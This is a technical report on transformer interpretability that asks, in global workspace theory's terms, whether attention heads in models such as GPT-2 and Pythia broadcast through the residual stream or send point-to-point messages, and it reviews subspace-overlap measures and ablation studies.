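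In 2026, Butlin and colleagues drew a more helpful distinction between a "privileged set" of representations, which a model can report and reason with, and a "privileged stream", in which shared mechanisms tie such representations together. In their example of a set without a stream, some representations are accessible because they help with arithmetic and others because they help with creative writing, and the two groups have little influence on each other. They think Gurnee and colleagues have shown a privileged set but have not conclusively shown a stream. They don't discuss the number of broadcasts, but a stream would fit a single broadcast, and a set without shared mechanisms would fit several.

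The arguments for the three views below are also reconstructions. Many of their premises come from published work, but the authors cited don't defend the views under these names.

### The single-broadcast view

The simplest argument for one broadcast is that every component reading the residual stream at a given step receives the same vector, and none receives one head's output alone. *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) calls the stream "globally shared" because components at different layers interact through it. Butlin and colleagues describe broadcasting in global workspace theory as distributing the same information to each module, and a shared vector appears to do this automatically.

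But the vector changes each time a component writes to it. At each position in GPT-2 small, components read 25 versions of the stream, which are the inputs to the 12 attention layers, the 12 MLPs and the unembedding. The 12 heads in a layer all read the same version. Taken literally, then, the argument implies 25 broadcasts in sequence, 12 of which are each read by only one MLP.

Another problem with the argument is that it would apply to any fully connected neural network, where every unit in a layer receives the same vector from the layer before. If that were enough for a global broadcast, a small network that recognises handwritten digits would make one at every layer.

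One signal can also carry many separate messages. A telephone cable can carry hundreds of calls as one varying voltage. We still count them as hundreds of calls because the equipment at the far end can separate them and each caller reaches a different person.

A better version of the view relies on coherence. The heads all work on the same text, and what they write may fit together into one description of it, as the parts of a visual scene do. This is close to what Dehaene and Naccache say about the J-space, but it doesn't support treating the entire sum as the broadcast. They point out that the J-space accounts for less than 10% of the variance in any layer. Routine information, such as the number of characters in the current line, stays outside the J-space unless a task requires it. Global workspace theory depends on a contrast between what the system broadcasts and what it processes locally,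 and the sum contains both. A defender of the single-broadcast view should therefore claim that one coherent part of the sum is the broadcast.

### The parallel-broadcast view

A radio aerial picks up every station in range as one fluctuating voltage. A receiver can separate the stations because each uses its own frequency band, and we don't count them as one broadcast just because they share an aerial. On the parallel-broadcast view, the heads' write subspaces work like frequency bands.

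According to *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?* (2023), human brains need a selective clearing-house because too much information would overload their other systems. An AI system with a high capacity might make large amounts of information available to many subsystems without a special workspace. The paper doesn't address the number of broadcasts, but if contents take turns in the brain because capacity is limited, a system with more capacity could broadcast several at once.

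The fact that each head has its own softmax is a weaker argument for counting 12 broadcasts. Each head does make its own selection, but no head's output excludes another's, whereas in global workspace theory the candidates that lose the competition stay out of the workspace. The 2023 survey noted a related difference, that attention weights its inputs by degrees and has nothing like ignition, the sudden all-or-nothing activation by which a content enters the brain's workspace.

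Counting one selection per head also makes the number of broadcasts depend on how we divide the layer into heads. In a layer with 12 heads, we can replace a head that has 64 value dimensions with two heads that have 32 each. Both new heads keep the original query and key matrices, and each gets half of the value and output matrices. They attend to the same positions, and their outputs add up to the original head's output. The model computes the same function, but the layer now has 13 heads and would count as making 13 broadcasts. If selections matter, we should count distinct selections rather than heads.

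The radio comparison holds despite these objections, because it concerns messages and not selections. It is weaker for the receivers, since a listener can tune a radio to any station, but the subspaces a transformer component reads are fixed after training. Even if a head writes to a subspace that no other head uses, its message has no effect unless a later component reads that subspace. Separate subspaces make parallel broadcasts possible, but many later components must also read each one.

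### The point-to-point view

On the point-to-point view, whether a message is a broadcast depends on how many components read it. A message that only one or two components use is not global, even if the model keeps it cleanly separate from other messages. So the more finely training divides the stream into private channels, the fewer broadcasts there may be. Counting subspaces would then overstate the number of broadcasts, since a model with many subspaces might make none.

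Global workspace theory allows for communication without broadcast. In Dehaene and Naccache's number experiments, an unseen stimulus influenced several stages of processing, including activity in the motor cortex, without becoming conscious. In the Conscious Turing Machine, processors can form direct links and exchange information through them without entering the tournament. A head that writes for one later head may be using the residual stream as such a link. The head that raises the score of "alph" after "R" could be another example, if only the unembedding uses its output.

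Some of the evidence for broadcast in language models is compatible with this view. Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that, on average, copy J-space vectors more strongly and faithfully than comparison vectors. Butlin and colleagues consider this inconclusive because an average can hide a lot of variation. Each of these heads might copy only part of the J-space, or copy it imperfectly.

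The point-to-point view has difficulty drawing the line between a private channel and a broadcast, and no author discussed here gives a minimum number of readers. Baars's wording makes the problem worse because he says a message goes to all the processors that can understand it. If only one component can understand a message, a private channel to that component would count as a broadcast. To avoid this, we need to require that the audience be wide in absolute terms, or at least that the content be available for uses the system has not prepared in advance.

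The number of readers also depends on how we count them. An MLP is one component with thousands of neurons, and content that reaches it might affect ten of them or a thousand. The count can also differ between one prompt and many. Suppose 60 heads can read a channel, but only two respond on any given prompt, and a different two each time. This looks like a private message on a single prompt, but over many prompts it looks like what Baars had in mind, because he wanted a message to reach every expert when nobody knows which experts will be useful.

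A later component can also broadcast a head's message. If only one MLP reads the head's output, but that MLP writes the same content in a direction that many components read, the content is broadcast from the MLP onwards. We would miss this if we measured only how many components read the head's output directly.

### Availability and uptake

All three views depend on what it means for a content to reach a component. There are at least three possibilities:

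- Presence: the content is somewhere in the vector that the component receives.
- Availability: the component's weights are sensitive to the direction that carries the content.
- Uptake: the content changes the component's output on this particular prompt.

A component can have the second without the third. Say the French direction adds 0.5 to the input of an MLP neuron that uses GPT-2's GELU function. If the rest of the stream gives the neuron an input of −3, the message moves the neuron's output only from −0.004 to −0.016. If the rest of the stream gives it an input of 1, the same message moves the output from 0.84 to 1.40. The neuron's weights are the same in both cases, so how much effect the message has depends on the rest of the stream.

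Presence in the stream is too weak a standard for broadcast, because everything in the stream is present to every component that reads it. The argument from the shared vector had this flaw. Requiring every component to use a content is too strong, at least for Baars, who didn't require every expert to use a message. It would also be strange if a content stopped being broadcast because some component was inactive.

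Most formulations of the theory suggest that broadcast means availability. Dehaene and Naccache write that any processor can read a broadcast content and act on it, and the 2023 survey defined global broadcast as availability to all modules. But the survey then applied a stricter standard to Perceiver IO, a network in which several kinds of input and output share one limited space. It concluded that this network lacks global broadcast, partly because only one output module acts on the shared information in any given trial.

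Uptake is still the best evidence of availability. *Beyond mimicry*, a framework for testing artificial intelligence, holds that a workspace test must show that internal states causally influence downstream modules. Otherwise the test can't distinguish global broadcasting from a sequence of processing stages that pass information along. Similarly, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, note that a model that processes both images and text can answer a question about an image incorrectly even when the necessary information is readable in its intermediate states. They therefore altered the representations of concepts as well as reading them out, and found that this could redirect the models' answers to questions requiring several steps of reasoning.

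Gurnee and colleagues gave a model a passage in Spanish and replaced the J-space representation of "Spanish" with that of "French". As Dehaene and Naccache describe the results, the model then named French as the language of the passage, gave "Bonjour" as the word for hello, and gave the franc as the currency before the euro. But when it continued the passage, it still wrote in Spanish, so routine prediction relied on something else. The experiment is good evidence that a wide range of tasks can use the same content. It doesn't show how many heads and MLPs read the representation, because a few components could serve many tasks.

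To count as broadcast, content must be available to many components. We can test this by changing the content and seeing which components' outputs change across a varied set of prompts. Only some of them need to respond to the change on any one prompt.

### Would the same reasoning split the brain's workspace?

If separate subspaces were enough to make separate broadcasts, the brain might not have a single workspace either. Semedo and colleagues (2019, *Cortical Areas Interact through a Communication Subspace*) recorded from groups of neurons in V1 and V2, two early visual areas, in macaques. They found that only a few dimensions of V1's activity helped predict V2's activity, and that these were not the dimensions along which V1 varied most. V2 therefore seems to receive a small part of what V1 represents, much as a transformer component reads a small part of the stream.

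This finding doesn't refute a single workspace in the brain. Communication between V1 and V2 is mostly local processing that should be unconscious according to global workspace theory, so its closest counterpart in a transformer is a point-to-point message. Even if the workspace network itself uses a different subspace for each receiving area, it could send the same content through all of them, which would still be one broadcast.

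The same defence must also be available for transformers. If two heads write to separate subspaces, or two components read from separate subspaces, we still have to know whether those subspaces carry different contents, and whether each content has a wide audience, before we can conclude that the model makes two broadcasts. This weakens the geometric argument for parallel broadcasts, but defenders of the single-broadcast view also have to show that the different subspaces carry one content.

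Granier and Senn (2025), in *Multihead self-attention in cortico-thalamic circuits*, propose a closer comparison, a theoretical model in which each attention head corresponds to one area of the cortex. The areas independently process different aspects of the input, such as shape, colour and motion. They then send their results to a nucleus of the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain, where they are added together as in a transformer. Granier and Senn estimate that a mouse cortex, with about 10 million neurons, could hold around 100 heads.

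Their model replaces the softmax with a simpler function because they consider a softmax hard for neurons to implement. It is still a proposal about how the circuits might work. If it is roughly right, brains also add up the outputs of many parallel selectors, so summing alone can't distinguish one broadcast from many. Whether the thalamic total counted as a broadcast would depend on which areas received it and what they could extract from it. We need to find out the same things about the residual stream.

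### Observations that would favour each view

Four kinds of measurement bear on the choice between the views. The predictions in the table are reconstructed from the arguments above.

| Measurement | Single broadcast | Parallel broadcasts | Point-to-point messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of subspaces | Heads write related content to shared directions | Heads write different contents to separate directions | Each writer's directions match those of a few specific readers |
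| Readers per channel | Many components read one main channel | Many components read each of several channels | One or two components read each channel |
| Format | Components throughout the model use one code | Components share a code, or each channel has a code that many components can read | Pairs of components use private codes |
| Competition | A new content weakens or displaces the current one | Several contents coexist at little cost | Messages interfere mainly when they share a reader |

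Overlap alone can't show whether there is one broadcast or many. We would expect little overlap from both parallel broadcasts and private messages, so we need to count the readers to tell them apart. A lot of overlap would favour a single broadcast only if the heads use the shared directions for compatible contents. If the contents are unrelated, the overlap is just interference. A common format is also ambiguous, because it lets many components read a content but doesn't limit how many contents the stream can hold.

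Competition between contents is the best test of whether there is one broadcast or several. Dehaene and Naccache suggest asking a model to hold two concepts at once and checking whether each makes it harder for the other to enter the J-space. They also suggest presenting a stimulus at gradually increasing strengths to see whether its representation switches on suddenly or grows smoothly. Both experiments would have to allow for normalisation, which slightly weakens every content in the stream whenever a component adds a new orthogonal one. A loss would be evidence of real competition if it were larger than this rescaling predicts, and larger for rival contents than for unrelated vectors of the same length.

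## How separate are the subspaces that heads use in trained models?

Most measurements of trained models concern overlap and the number of readers, because researchers can estimate both from a model's weights without running it. The results cover three kinds of pair:

- An earlier writer and a later reader. If their subspaces overlap, a channel connects them.
- Two writers. If their subspaces overlap, their messages share directions and may reinforce each other or interfere.
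- Two readers. If their subspaces overlap, they pick up the same part of the stream.

We can't infer one kind of overlap from another. For example, two heads may write to perpendicular subspaces while a third head reads from both.

### Two measures of overlap

Elhage and colleagues introduced the composition score to test whether one head reads what another has written. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, extended it to neurons and embeddings and called it the coupling coefficient:

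C = ‖RW‖ / (‖R‖ × ‖W‖)

W is the writer's matrix, R is the reader's matrix, and ‖ ‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the writer is a head, W is its OV matrix. R depends on the later head's input: for values it is that head's OV matrix, and for keys and queries it is the product of that head's query and key matrices. Each pair of heads therefore has three scores. Like the virtual weights in Section 1, C is zero if the reader is insensitive to everything the writer can write. Dividing by the norms keeps C between 0 and 1 however large the weights are.

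An equivalent formula shows what C measures. We can break any matrix down into perpendicular directions that it reads or writes, each with its own strength. Let pₖ be the share of the reader's total squared strength that lies in its k-th direction, qₗ the same share for the writer's l-th direction, and θₖₗ the angle between the two. Then

C² = Σₖₗ pₖ qₗ cos²θₖₗ

C² is a weighted average of squared cosines. If we rotate one component's directions at random, each squared cosine averages 1/d, where d is the width of the residual stream, so C² also averages 1/d whatever the strengths are. In GPT-2 small, this chance level is 1/768, or about 0.0013. Two 64-dimensional subspaces that coincide exactly, with equal strength in every direction, have a C² of 1/64, which is 12 times chance.

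Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, used a measure that ignores the strengths. It relies on principal angles. To find them, pick one direction from each subspace so that the angle between the two is as small as possible. Then pick another pair in the same way, perpendicular to the directions already chosen, and continue until the 64 dimensions run out. The projection kernel adds up the squared cosines of the 64 angles:

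PK = cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + … + cos²θ₆₄

Identical 64-dimensional subspaces score 64, and orthogonal ones score 0. Subspaces that share exactly ten directions and are otherwise orthogonal score 10. Two random 64-dimensional subspaces of a 768-dimensional stream score about 64²/768 ≈ 5.3, because many of their directions are slightly aligned. An approximation by Yamagiwa and colleagues gives this random score a standard deviation of only about 0.1, so a score of 6 would be far above chance.

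PK and C² can disagree. Suppose that in a four-dimensional stream, a head writes to the first two coordinates, and a later component reads the second and third with equal strength. The two planes share one direction, so PK is 1, which is the chance level for two planes in four dimensions (2²/4). If 90% of the head's squared strength is in the second coordinate, C² is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, above its chance level of 0.25. If 10% is, C² is 0.05, below chance. PK is 1 in both cases.

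In GPT-2 small the measures mostly agree, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89 across all pairs of heads. Among pairs in the top 3% on at least one measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Part of this drop is a selection effect, since a pair needs a high score on only one measure to be included. But the low correlations also mean that a list of the strongest connections depends on the measure.

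Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the projection kernel and the composition score on heads with known roles in indirect object identification, where the model has to complete a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The projection kernel was better at ranking pairs involving these heads near the top, with an average precision-recall score of 0.395 against 0.265 for the composition score. The researchers note that the composition score may pick up relationships that this task doesn't involve.

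### Most head pairs differ from chance, but not by much

Wang calculated C for every pair of writer and reader in seven models. Among pairs of heads, he counted those with C² at least two standard deviations above chance, which he calls super-coupled, and those at least two below, which he calls avoidant.

| Model | Keys (above / below) | Queries (above / below) | Values (above / below) |
|---|---|---|---|
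| GPT-2 small | 55% / 34% | 61% / 27% | 25% / 65% |
| GPT-2 medium | 54% / 28% | 62% / 20% | 25% / 58% |
| GPT-2 large | 63% / 23% | 70% / 15% | 32% / 51% |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 40% / 39% | 48% / 33% | 24% / 57% |
| Pythia-160m | 50% / 27% | 65% / 16% | 21% / 63% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 55% / 14% | 52% / 12% | 27% / 50% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 84% / 4% | 50% / 10% | 31% / 50% |

In each trained model, 70–89% of head pairs are far above or below chance, averaged over the three types of connection. In a randomly initialised model, only 2–3% are beyond each threshold.

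These percentages measure how reliably the pairs differ from chance, not how large the differences are. We can estimate the size from one of Wang's examples, a pair of heads in GPT-2 small that scores 15.7 standard deviations above chance, about the same as the median super-coupled key connection in that model. An orthogonal pair with the same strengths would score 36 standard deviations below chance, so the example pair's C² is about 1.4 times the chance level. By the same conversion, the median avoidant value connection, at 10 standard deviations below chance, would have a C² about 28% lower than chance. This is a rough guide because the standard deviation varies between pairs, but it suggests that a typical avoidant pair is far from orthogonal. The separation is much less clean than that of radio stations on their own frequency bands, although a modest average can include a strong connection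 in one or two dimensions.

Only the values determine what a later head copies, so the difference between values and the other two types in the table suggests that later heads use earlier heads' outputs more to choose which positions to attend to than as content to copy. If those outputs were broadcast to all the heads for any purpose, we would expect strong connections of both kinds. However, the table leaves out the MLPs, which may be the main users of the content.

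The two patterns also appear at different times in training. After 1,000 steps, 61% of key connections and 73% of query connections in Pythia-160m were above chance, and none were below. The share of avoidant value connections rose from 7% at step 1,000 to 45% at step 4,000 and 63% at the end of training. The patterns appeared in the same order in Pythia-2.8B. Heads may first learn to use each other's outputs, and training may then reduce the interference this causes. Wang does not test this explanation, and considers it an open question why value connections are mostly avoidant.

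The models in this census are small and old by current standards. The Pythia models are the newest, from 2023, and the largest has 6.9 billion parameters. Yamagiwa and colleagues studied only models with fewer than a billion parameters. They point out that many recent models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of key and value matrices. The heads in each group therefore have identical read subspaces for keys and values, so some of the overlap in grouped-query models is built in rather than learned.

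### How many readers does a head have?

Nearly half of all head connections in GPT-2 small are super-coupled, which is too many for a useful map. Wang therefore compared each connection with others of the same type and the same distance between layers, and kept only the 1,051 of 28,512 (3.7%) that stood out. Two heads can have up to three connections, so these 1,051 link 717 pairs of heads.

A head that is not in the last layer has 72 later heads on average. From these figures, we estimate that it is linked to about 5 of them on the strict criterion. If we count every super-coupled connection instead, about 40 later heads read from it through their keys and 44 through their queries, but only 18 through their values. Communication between heads looks point-to-point on the strict count and closer to broadcast on the loose one, and global workspace theory doesn't specify which threshold to use.

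The averages also hide large differences between heads. In Wang's map, the first two layers contain mostly what he calls broadcasting heads, which many later heads read, while the middle and later layers contain mostly receivers. This is partly unavoidable, since earlier heads have more heads after them. But the proportion of linked pairs also rises with distance, from about 6% for adjacent layers to 13–14% for layers ten or eleven apart, and only heads in the first two layers can write across such distances. So more heads probably read the early heads than position alone would explain. However, according to Yamagiwa and colleagues, the composition score tends to favour distant pairs more than the projection kernel does.

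Even these early heads don't connect strongly to every later layer. In the full census, heads in the first layer have mostly avoidant connections to heads in the next seven layers. Their strong connections are to heads in the last two layers and to the unembedding. Their outputs stay in the residual stream for most of the forward pass before reaching the components that mainly read them.

Wang also looked for communities, meaning groups of heads with more links among themselves than to other heads. An algorithm sorted 133 of the 144 heads into five communities of 19 to 38 heads, each spanning at least eight of the twelve layers. The other 11 heads had no links. The proportion of links that stay inside a community is about 28 percentage points higher than we would expect from the number of links each head has. The communities are therefore real, but many links still run between them. A message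 that stayed within one community would reach more heads than the point-to-point view predicts but fewer than a global broadcast needs.

The best candidates for private channels are between neurons. GPT-2 small has 623 million pairs of an earlier and a later neuron. By chance, about 14 of these pairs would have a cosine above 0.2 in absolute value between the earlier neuron's write direction and the later neuron's read direction. Wang found 140,927. In 2,066 of these, which he calls wires, the cosine is at least 0.5. The vast majority of neuron pairs are no more aligned than chance would predict.

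All of these results describe channels that the weights make possible, not messages that pass through them on a given prompt. Wang acknowledges this limit, and for the wires he also checked activity on ordinary text. The median correlation between wired neurons was 0.31 in absolute value, compared with 0.03 for random pairs. This is evidence that the wires are in use, though wired neurons could also correlate because they respond to the same feature of the text.

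### A hub in the fifth layer

Head L4H7 in GPT-2 small (layer 4, head 7, both counted from 0) stands out in Yamagiwa and colleagues' projection-kernel analysis. Many earlier heads write to the subspace it reads its values from, and many later heads read from the subspace it writes to. It ranks first among the model's heads both as a destination for value connections and as a source for key connections.

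L4H7 is an identity head, meaning that it attends almost entirely to its own position. It reads what is already in the stream there and writes something back. This would make sense if it moved content from directions that earlier heads write to into directions that many later heads read. Several private messages could then become broadcasts from the fifth layer onwards, much as some heads in a larger model copy J-space content.

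The evidence for this interpretation is still thin. As Yamagiwa and colleagues point out, we don't know what L4H7 adds, because earlier heads' outputs stay in the stream anyway. The projection kernel also compares the head's value and output subspaces separately, so it doesn't measure what the head does between reading and writing. L4H7 might write a negative copy of what it reads, like the heads that Elhage and colleagues suspected of clearing space in the stream, and so cancel messages rather than pass them on. Switching the head off and measuring which later components change would help decide between these possibilities.

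The pattern is not unique to GPT-2. BLOOM-560M, a multilingual model from 2022, also has identity heads with many strong connections on both sides.

### Removing a community of heads

To test whether his map corresponds to anything the model does, Wang removed one of the five communities, a group of 30 heads that contains all five of the model's main induction heads. Induction heads let a model continue a repeated sequence, and they depend on messages from other heads. If "A B" occurred earlier and the current token is "A", a previous-token head has already recorded at the position of "B" that the token before it was "A". An induction head at the current position uses that record to attend to "B" and raises the score of "B" as the next token.

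The test text was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. GPT-2 small's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, was 12.61 on the first block and 0.21 on the second. The difference of 12.40 is the benefit of copying. Wang then replaced the output of each of the 30 heads with its average over many prompts, so that it no longer depended on the text. This removed 94.7% of the benefit. Doing the same to random sets of 30 heads from the same layers removed a median of 1.9%.

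| Heads removed | Number of heads | Copying benefit lost |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads | 5 | 60.8% |
| Main previous-token head | 1 | 1.9% |
| Other members of the community | 24 | 13.5% |
| All members except the induction heads | 25 | 72.9% |
| Whole community | 30 | 94.7% |

A large effect was expected because the community includes the induction heads, so the results for the other 25 heads are more informative. Removing the previous-token head alone reduces the benefit by 1.9% and removing the other 24 reduces it by 13.5%, but removing all 25 reduces it by 72.9%. The previous-token head and the other 24 can therefore largely compensate for each other's removal. This looks like a coalition of heads contributing to the same message, which supports the idea that separate writers don't always write separate contents. The experiment shows that the message has many writers, but it doesn't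 show that many heads read it, because the known readers are a handful of induction heads.

Wang did not remove the other four communities, so we don't know whether they have equally clear functions. The result was similar in GPT-2 medium, where removing the community eliminated 93.4% of the benefit, compared with 2.0% for random sets. Results for some other models are harder to interpret. In GPT-Neo, removing random sets of heads eliminated 63.5% or 97.1% of the benefit, depending on how Wang matched them to the community. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, which makes it too large to call a specialised group.

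### Removing two shared directions

A second experiment removed directions instead of heads. Wang first calculated how much of the reading and writing done by the heads, the embeddings and the unembedding lies along each direction of the stream, weighting every matrix equally. From the ten directions with the highest totals, he chose the two that carry the most information about a token's position compared with information about its identity. He then deleted these two directions from the stream before every layer and before the unembedding.

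| Model | Copying benefit lost | Rise in loss on ordinary text | Copying benefit lost with two random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3% | 1.6 | 0.2% |
| GPT-2 medium | 82.5% | 3.4 | 1.3% |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8% | 1.3 | 0.1% |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8% | 8.1 | 3.0% |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9% | 9.7 | 0.2% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5% | 8.6 | 0.2% |

Deleting two directions out of several hundred or several thousand removed 82–96% of the copying benefit in six models. At first sight, this is strong evidence that the whole model depends on a single main channel.

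The third column weakens that interpretation. A model that gave about 50,000 tokens equal probability would have a loss of about 10.8, so a rise of 8 to 10 means that the Pythia models could hardly predict text at all and would be expected to lose the ability to copy too. The damage was more selective in the GPT-2 models. In GPT-2 small, the loss on the first random block rose by only 0.28, while the loss on the repeated block rose from 0.25 to 11.89.

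Deleting a different pair of directions can also remove most of the copying benefit. Wang deleted the two along which the stream varies most on ordinary text. In GPT-2 small, this removed 87.4% of the benefit, but the loss on ordinary text rose by 7.0 instead of 1.6. Deleting a direction that contributes a lot to the stream's length changes the normalisation of everything else, so some of the damage may come from that change rather than from the lost information.

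If the GPT-2 result does reflect a shared channel, the channel mainly carries information about each token's position in the text. Many components may need this information, but the model supplies it at every token without selecting it over anything else. Under the definition in Section 3, a broadcast must be selected as well as widely available, so this positional information doesn't qualify.

### Do heads in the same layer use the same directions?

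The single-broadcast and parallel-broadcast views imply different amounts of overlap between writers, and Wang's coefficient doesn't measure that overlap. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) compared the heads in one layer of a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. They gave more weight to directions in which the model's activity varies, since overlap in an unused direction has no effect. The heads' write subspaces overlapped about as much as random ones or slightly more, and their read subspaces about as much or slightly less. They describe both differences from random as very weak.

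Most of the heads in this layer attend partly to the previous token, and they share one mechanism for selecting it. Bushnaq and colleagues split the layer's weights into simple parts that can span several heads. When they removed one part of the query weights, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had attended strongly to them. The heads copy different information from the previous token, and Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that using several heads may let the model carry more information about that token than one head could.

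This result complicates the parallel-broadcast view. The heads use largely different subspaces, as that view requires, but together they may be transmitting one description of the previous token. The result also supports counting distinct selections instead of heads, because several heads make roughly the same selection.

Heads with similar functions tend to use similar subspaces. Yamagiwa and colleagues compared the query, key, value and output subspaces of heads in GPT-2 small with those of the same type in other heads. A pair of heads with the same role scored as more similar than a pair without a common role about 81% of the time. This average covers both reading and writing, and includes pairs of heads in different layers.

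*Flag Varieties* (Xiao, Sui and Ruan, 2026) found more overlap than Bushnaq and colleagues did, but examined only the subspaces from which heads compute their queries. It measured overlap as the average projection kernel between heads in the same layer, divided by the kernel's maximum. The overlap was 0.188 in GPT-2 small, compared with 0.083 by chance (projection kernels of about 12 and 5.3). In the newer Llama-3.2-1B, it was 0.100, compared with 0.031 by chance. Overlap was above chance in every layer of both models, and exactly at chance in an untrained GPT-2 small.

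So the heads in a layer partly rely on the same information to compute their attention weights. They may still write to different directions, because a head's query and output matrices are separate. Xiao and colleagues add that their average cannot distinguish a few nearly identical heads from many that overlap a little.

Another way to look for overlap between writers is to run the model and count the dimensions their combined output occupies. Wang and colleagues, who did not work on the communication map, did this for a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They removed the attention output, then restored it one direction at a time, starting with the directions in which it varied most. Restoring 39.1% of the dimensions recovered over 99% of the lost performance. The MLP output needed 95.3% of its dimensions to reach the same level, and the residual stream needed 96.9%. Attention outputs also had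 a lower effective dimensionality than MLP outputs or the residual stream in versions of GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. This study is therefore the best evidence in this report that such results extend beyond the oldest models.

Llama-3.1-8B has 32 heads per layer with 128 dimensions each, so together they could fill all 4,096 dimensions of the residual stream. In practice, about 1,600 dimensions are enough, the equivalent of 12 or 13 heads. Wang and colleagues traced much of this compression to the output projection, which further weakens directions in which the heads' results already vary little. They suggest that the heads' write subspaces overlap. If so, many heads in a layer share directions, and a later component will often receive a mixture of their outputs.

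But the heads could also span 1,600 dimensions in total without overlapping, if each used only about 50 of its 128. Their messages would then be narrow but still separable. Both cases give the same total, so we can't tell them apart without measuring how many dimensions each head uses.

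## Is one attention head one communication channel?

Most of the overlap measurements in Section 4 treat a head as one writer and one reader. This fits the simplest version of the parallel-broadcast view, in which each head makes its own broadcast. But a head in GPT-2 small can write in 64 dimensions, which leaves room for several unrelated messages. Some messages may also be split across several heads.

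### Channels narrower than a head

Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), in *Talking Heads*, looked for channels inside individual heads of GPT-2 small. They used the singular value decomposition, the breakdown into perpendicular directions mentioned in Section 4. It expresses a head's OV matrix as a sum of 64 components:

OₕVₕ = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + s₆₄u₆₄v₆₄ᵀ

Component k takes the dot product of its input with the direction vₖ, multiplies it by the strength sₖ, and writes the result along the direction uₖ. Each component therefore reads from one dimension of the stream and writes to one dimension.

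The test case was indirect object identification, the task from Section 4 in which the model has to answer "Mary" rather than "John". Earlier research had found that the heads involved work in three stages:

- A duplicate-token head, L3H0, detects that "John" has occurred before.
- Four inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pick this up through their values and write a signal of their own.
- Mover heads such as L9H9 read that signal through their queries, attend less to "John", and copy "Mary".

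The composition score was too noisy to pick out these connections between whole heads, but it was much clearer between components. One component of L8H6 connects to L9H9 with a score 5 standard deviations above the average for the head's other 63 components. The other inhibition heads also have a dominant component, and the duplicate-token head has two. Each inhibition head therefore sends its signal mainly through one dimension, and the duplicate-token head sends its signal through two.

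A whole-head score can be close to chance even when such a channel exists. For example, suppose a writer and a reader each have 64 equally strong components, with one write direction exactly matching one read direction and the rest aligned at random. The squared score for the whole writer is only about 16% above chance, while the score for the matching component alone is 12 times chance.

Not every channel is this narrow. Merullo and colleagues found no dominant component in the connection from a previous-token head to an induction head. This is unsurprising if the channel has to distinguish between 50,000 possible tokens, which would be hard to do in one or two dimensions.

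### Removing and rescaling the inhibition signal

To test whether the model uses these components, Merullo and colleagues measured how much more L9H9 attends to the correct name than to the first mention of the repeated one. This inhibition score is 1 if all the attention goes to the correct name and −1 if it all goes to the other. Removing one head's dominant component generally reduced the score by 7–14%, although the effect was weak for L7H3. These effects are modest, but three other heads were still sending the signal each time.

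In the reverse experiment, the researchers kept only the best-connected component of each inhibition head and removed the other 63. The score fell from about 0.7 to 0.3. When they kept each head's strongest component instead, it fell to 0.04. So one dimension per head preserves almost half of the effect, and it is not the dimension in which the head writes most strongly.

They then replaced a head's whole output with a multiple of one component's write direction. Depending on the multiplier, L9H9 attended less to either the first name or the second, regardless of which names the sentence contained. The signal therefore means something like "avoid the second name" rather than "avoid John". Neither components with other functions nor randomly chosen heads had this effect.

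Swapping the signal between sentences that called for different answers removed 97.5% of the model's average preference for the correct name, but changed the model's choice in only 35% of cases. So the channel strongly influences the answer but does not fully control it.

### A list that overcrowds its channel

The same channel helps the model keep track of lists. Merullo and colleagues gave GPT-2 small a shopping list, then the same items reordered with one left out, and the model had to supply the missing item. They wrote 250 prompts for each list length from 3 to 20 items. Accuracy fell as the lists got longer, and the model tended to answer with the last item whether or not it was correct.

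With more than two items, changing one component could direct L9H9 only to the first or last item. The researchers therefore varied three components together, one from L7H9 and two from L8H6, and tested a grid of 9,261 combinations of values. For short lists, this three-dimensional space divided neatly into one region for each list position. Each additional item added a wedge-shaped region between those for the first and last items. At around nine or ten items, the wedges became small and began to break up.

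Setting the three components to the region for the correct item raised accuracy on three-item lists from 64% to 86%. On eight-item lists, accuracy reached about 51%, roughly the unmodified model's accuracy on four-item lists. The researchers needed to know the correct position to choose the region, so the gain measures how well the rest of the model uses a correct signal, not how well the model could produce one.

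This is a capacity limit, and items compete for the available space, as contents do in a global workspace. But the limit applies to only three dimensions out of 768. If a model fails when handling too many things at once, the cause may be one crowded channel rather than a bottleneck in the whole stream. The competition test in Section 3 would have to distinguish these cases, for example by checking whether a long list also weakens contents unrelated to lists.

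Larger models also get worse as lists grow, but more slowly. Pythia-6.9B performed well up to about ten items. Merullo and colleagues did not establish whether it uses the same mechanism, and they expect larger models can develop channels with more capacity.

The list channel does not correspond to a single attention head. Two of its three dimensions come from one head, and the third comes from a head in another layer.

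### Attention superposition

An attention operation here means a rule for where to attend and what to copy from there. A layer might perform more distinct operations than it has heads by spreading the operations across the heads. Researchers call this attention superposition, by analogy with the superposition of features.

Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a toy model of this kind. Jermyn, Olah and Conerly generated data with five operations, each with its own attention pattern and OV weights, and trained a model with only two heads to reproduce the result. The model learned to mix the five patterns and five sets of OV weights into two of each. The operations' arrangement strongly resembled the geometry of features in superposition. This happened when the OV weights were sparse (mostly zero), but generally not when they were dense. This preliminary result shows that two heads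 can share five operations, but the model received the attention patterns instead of computing them from queries and keys.

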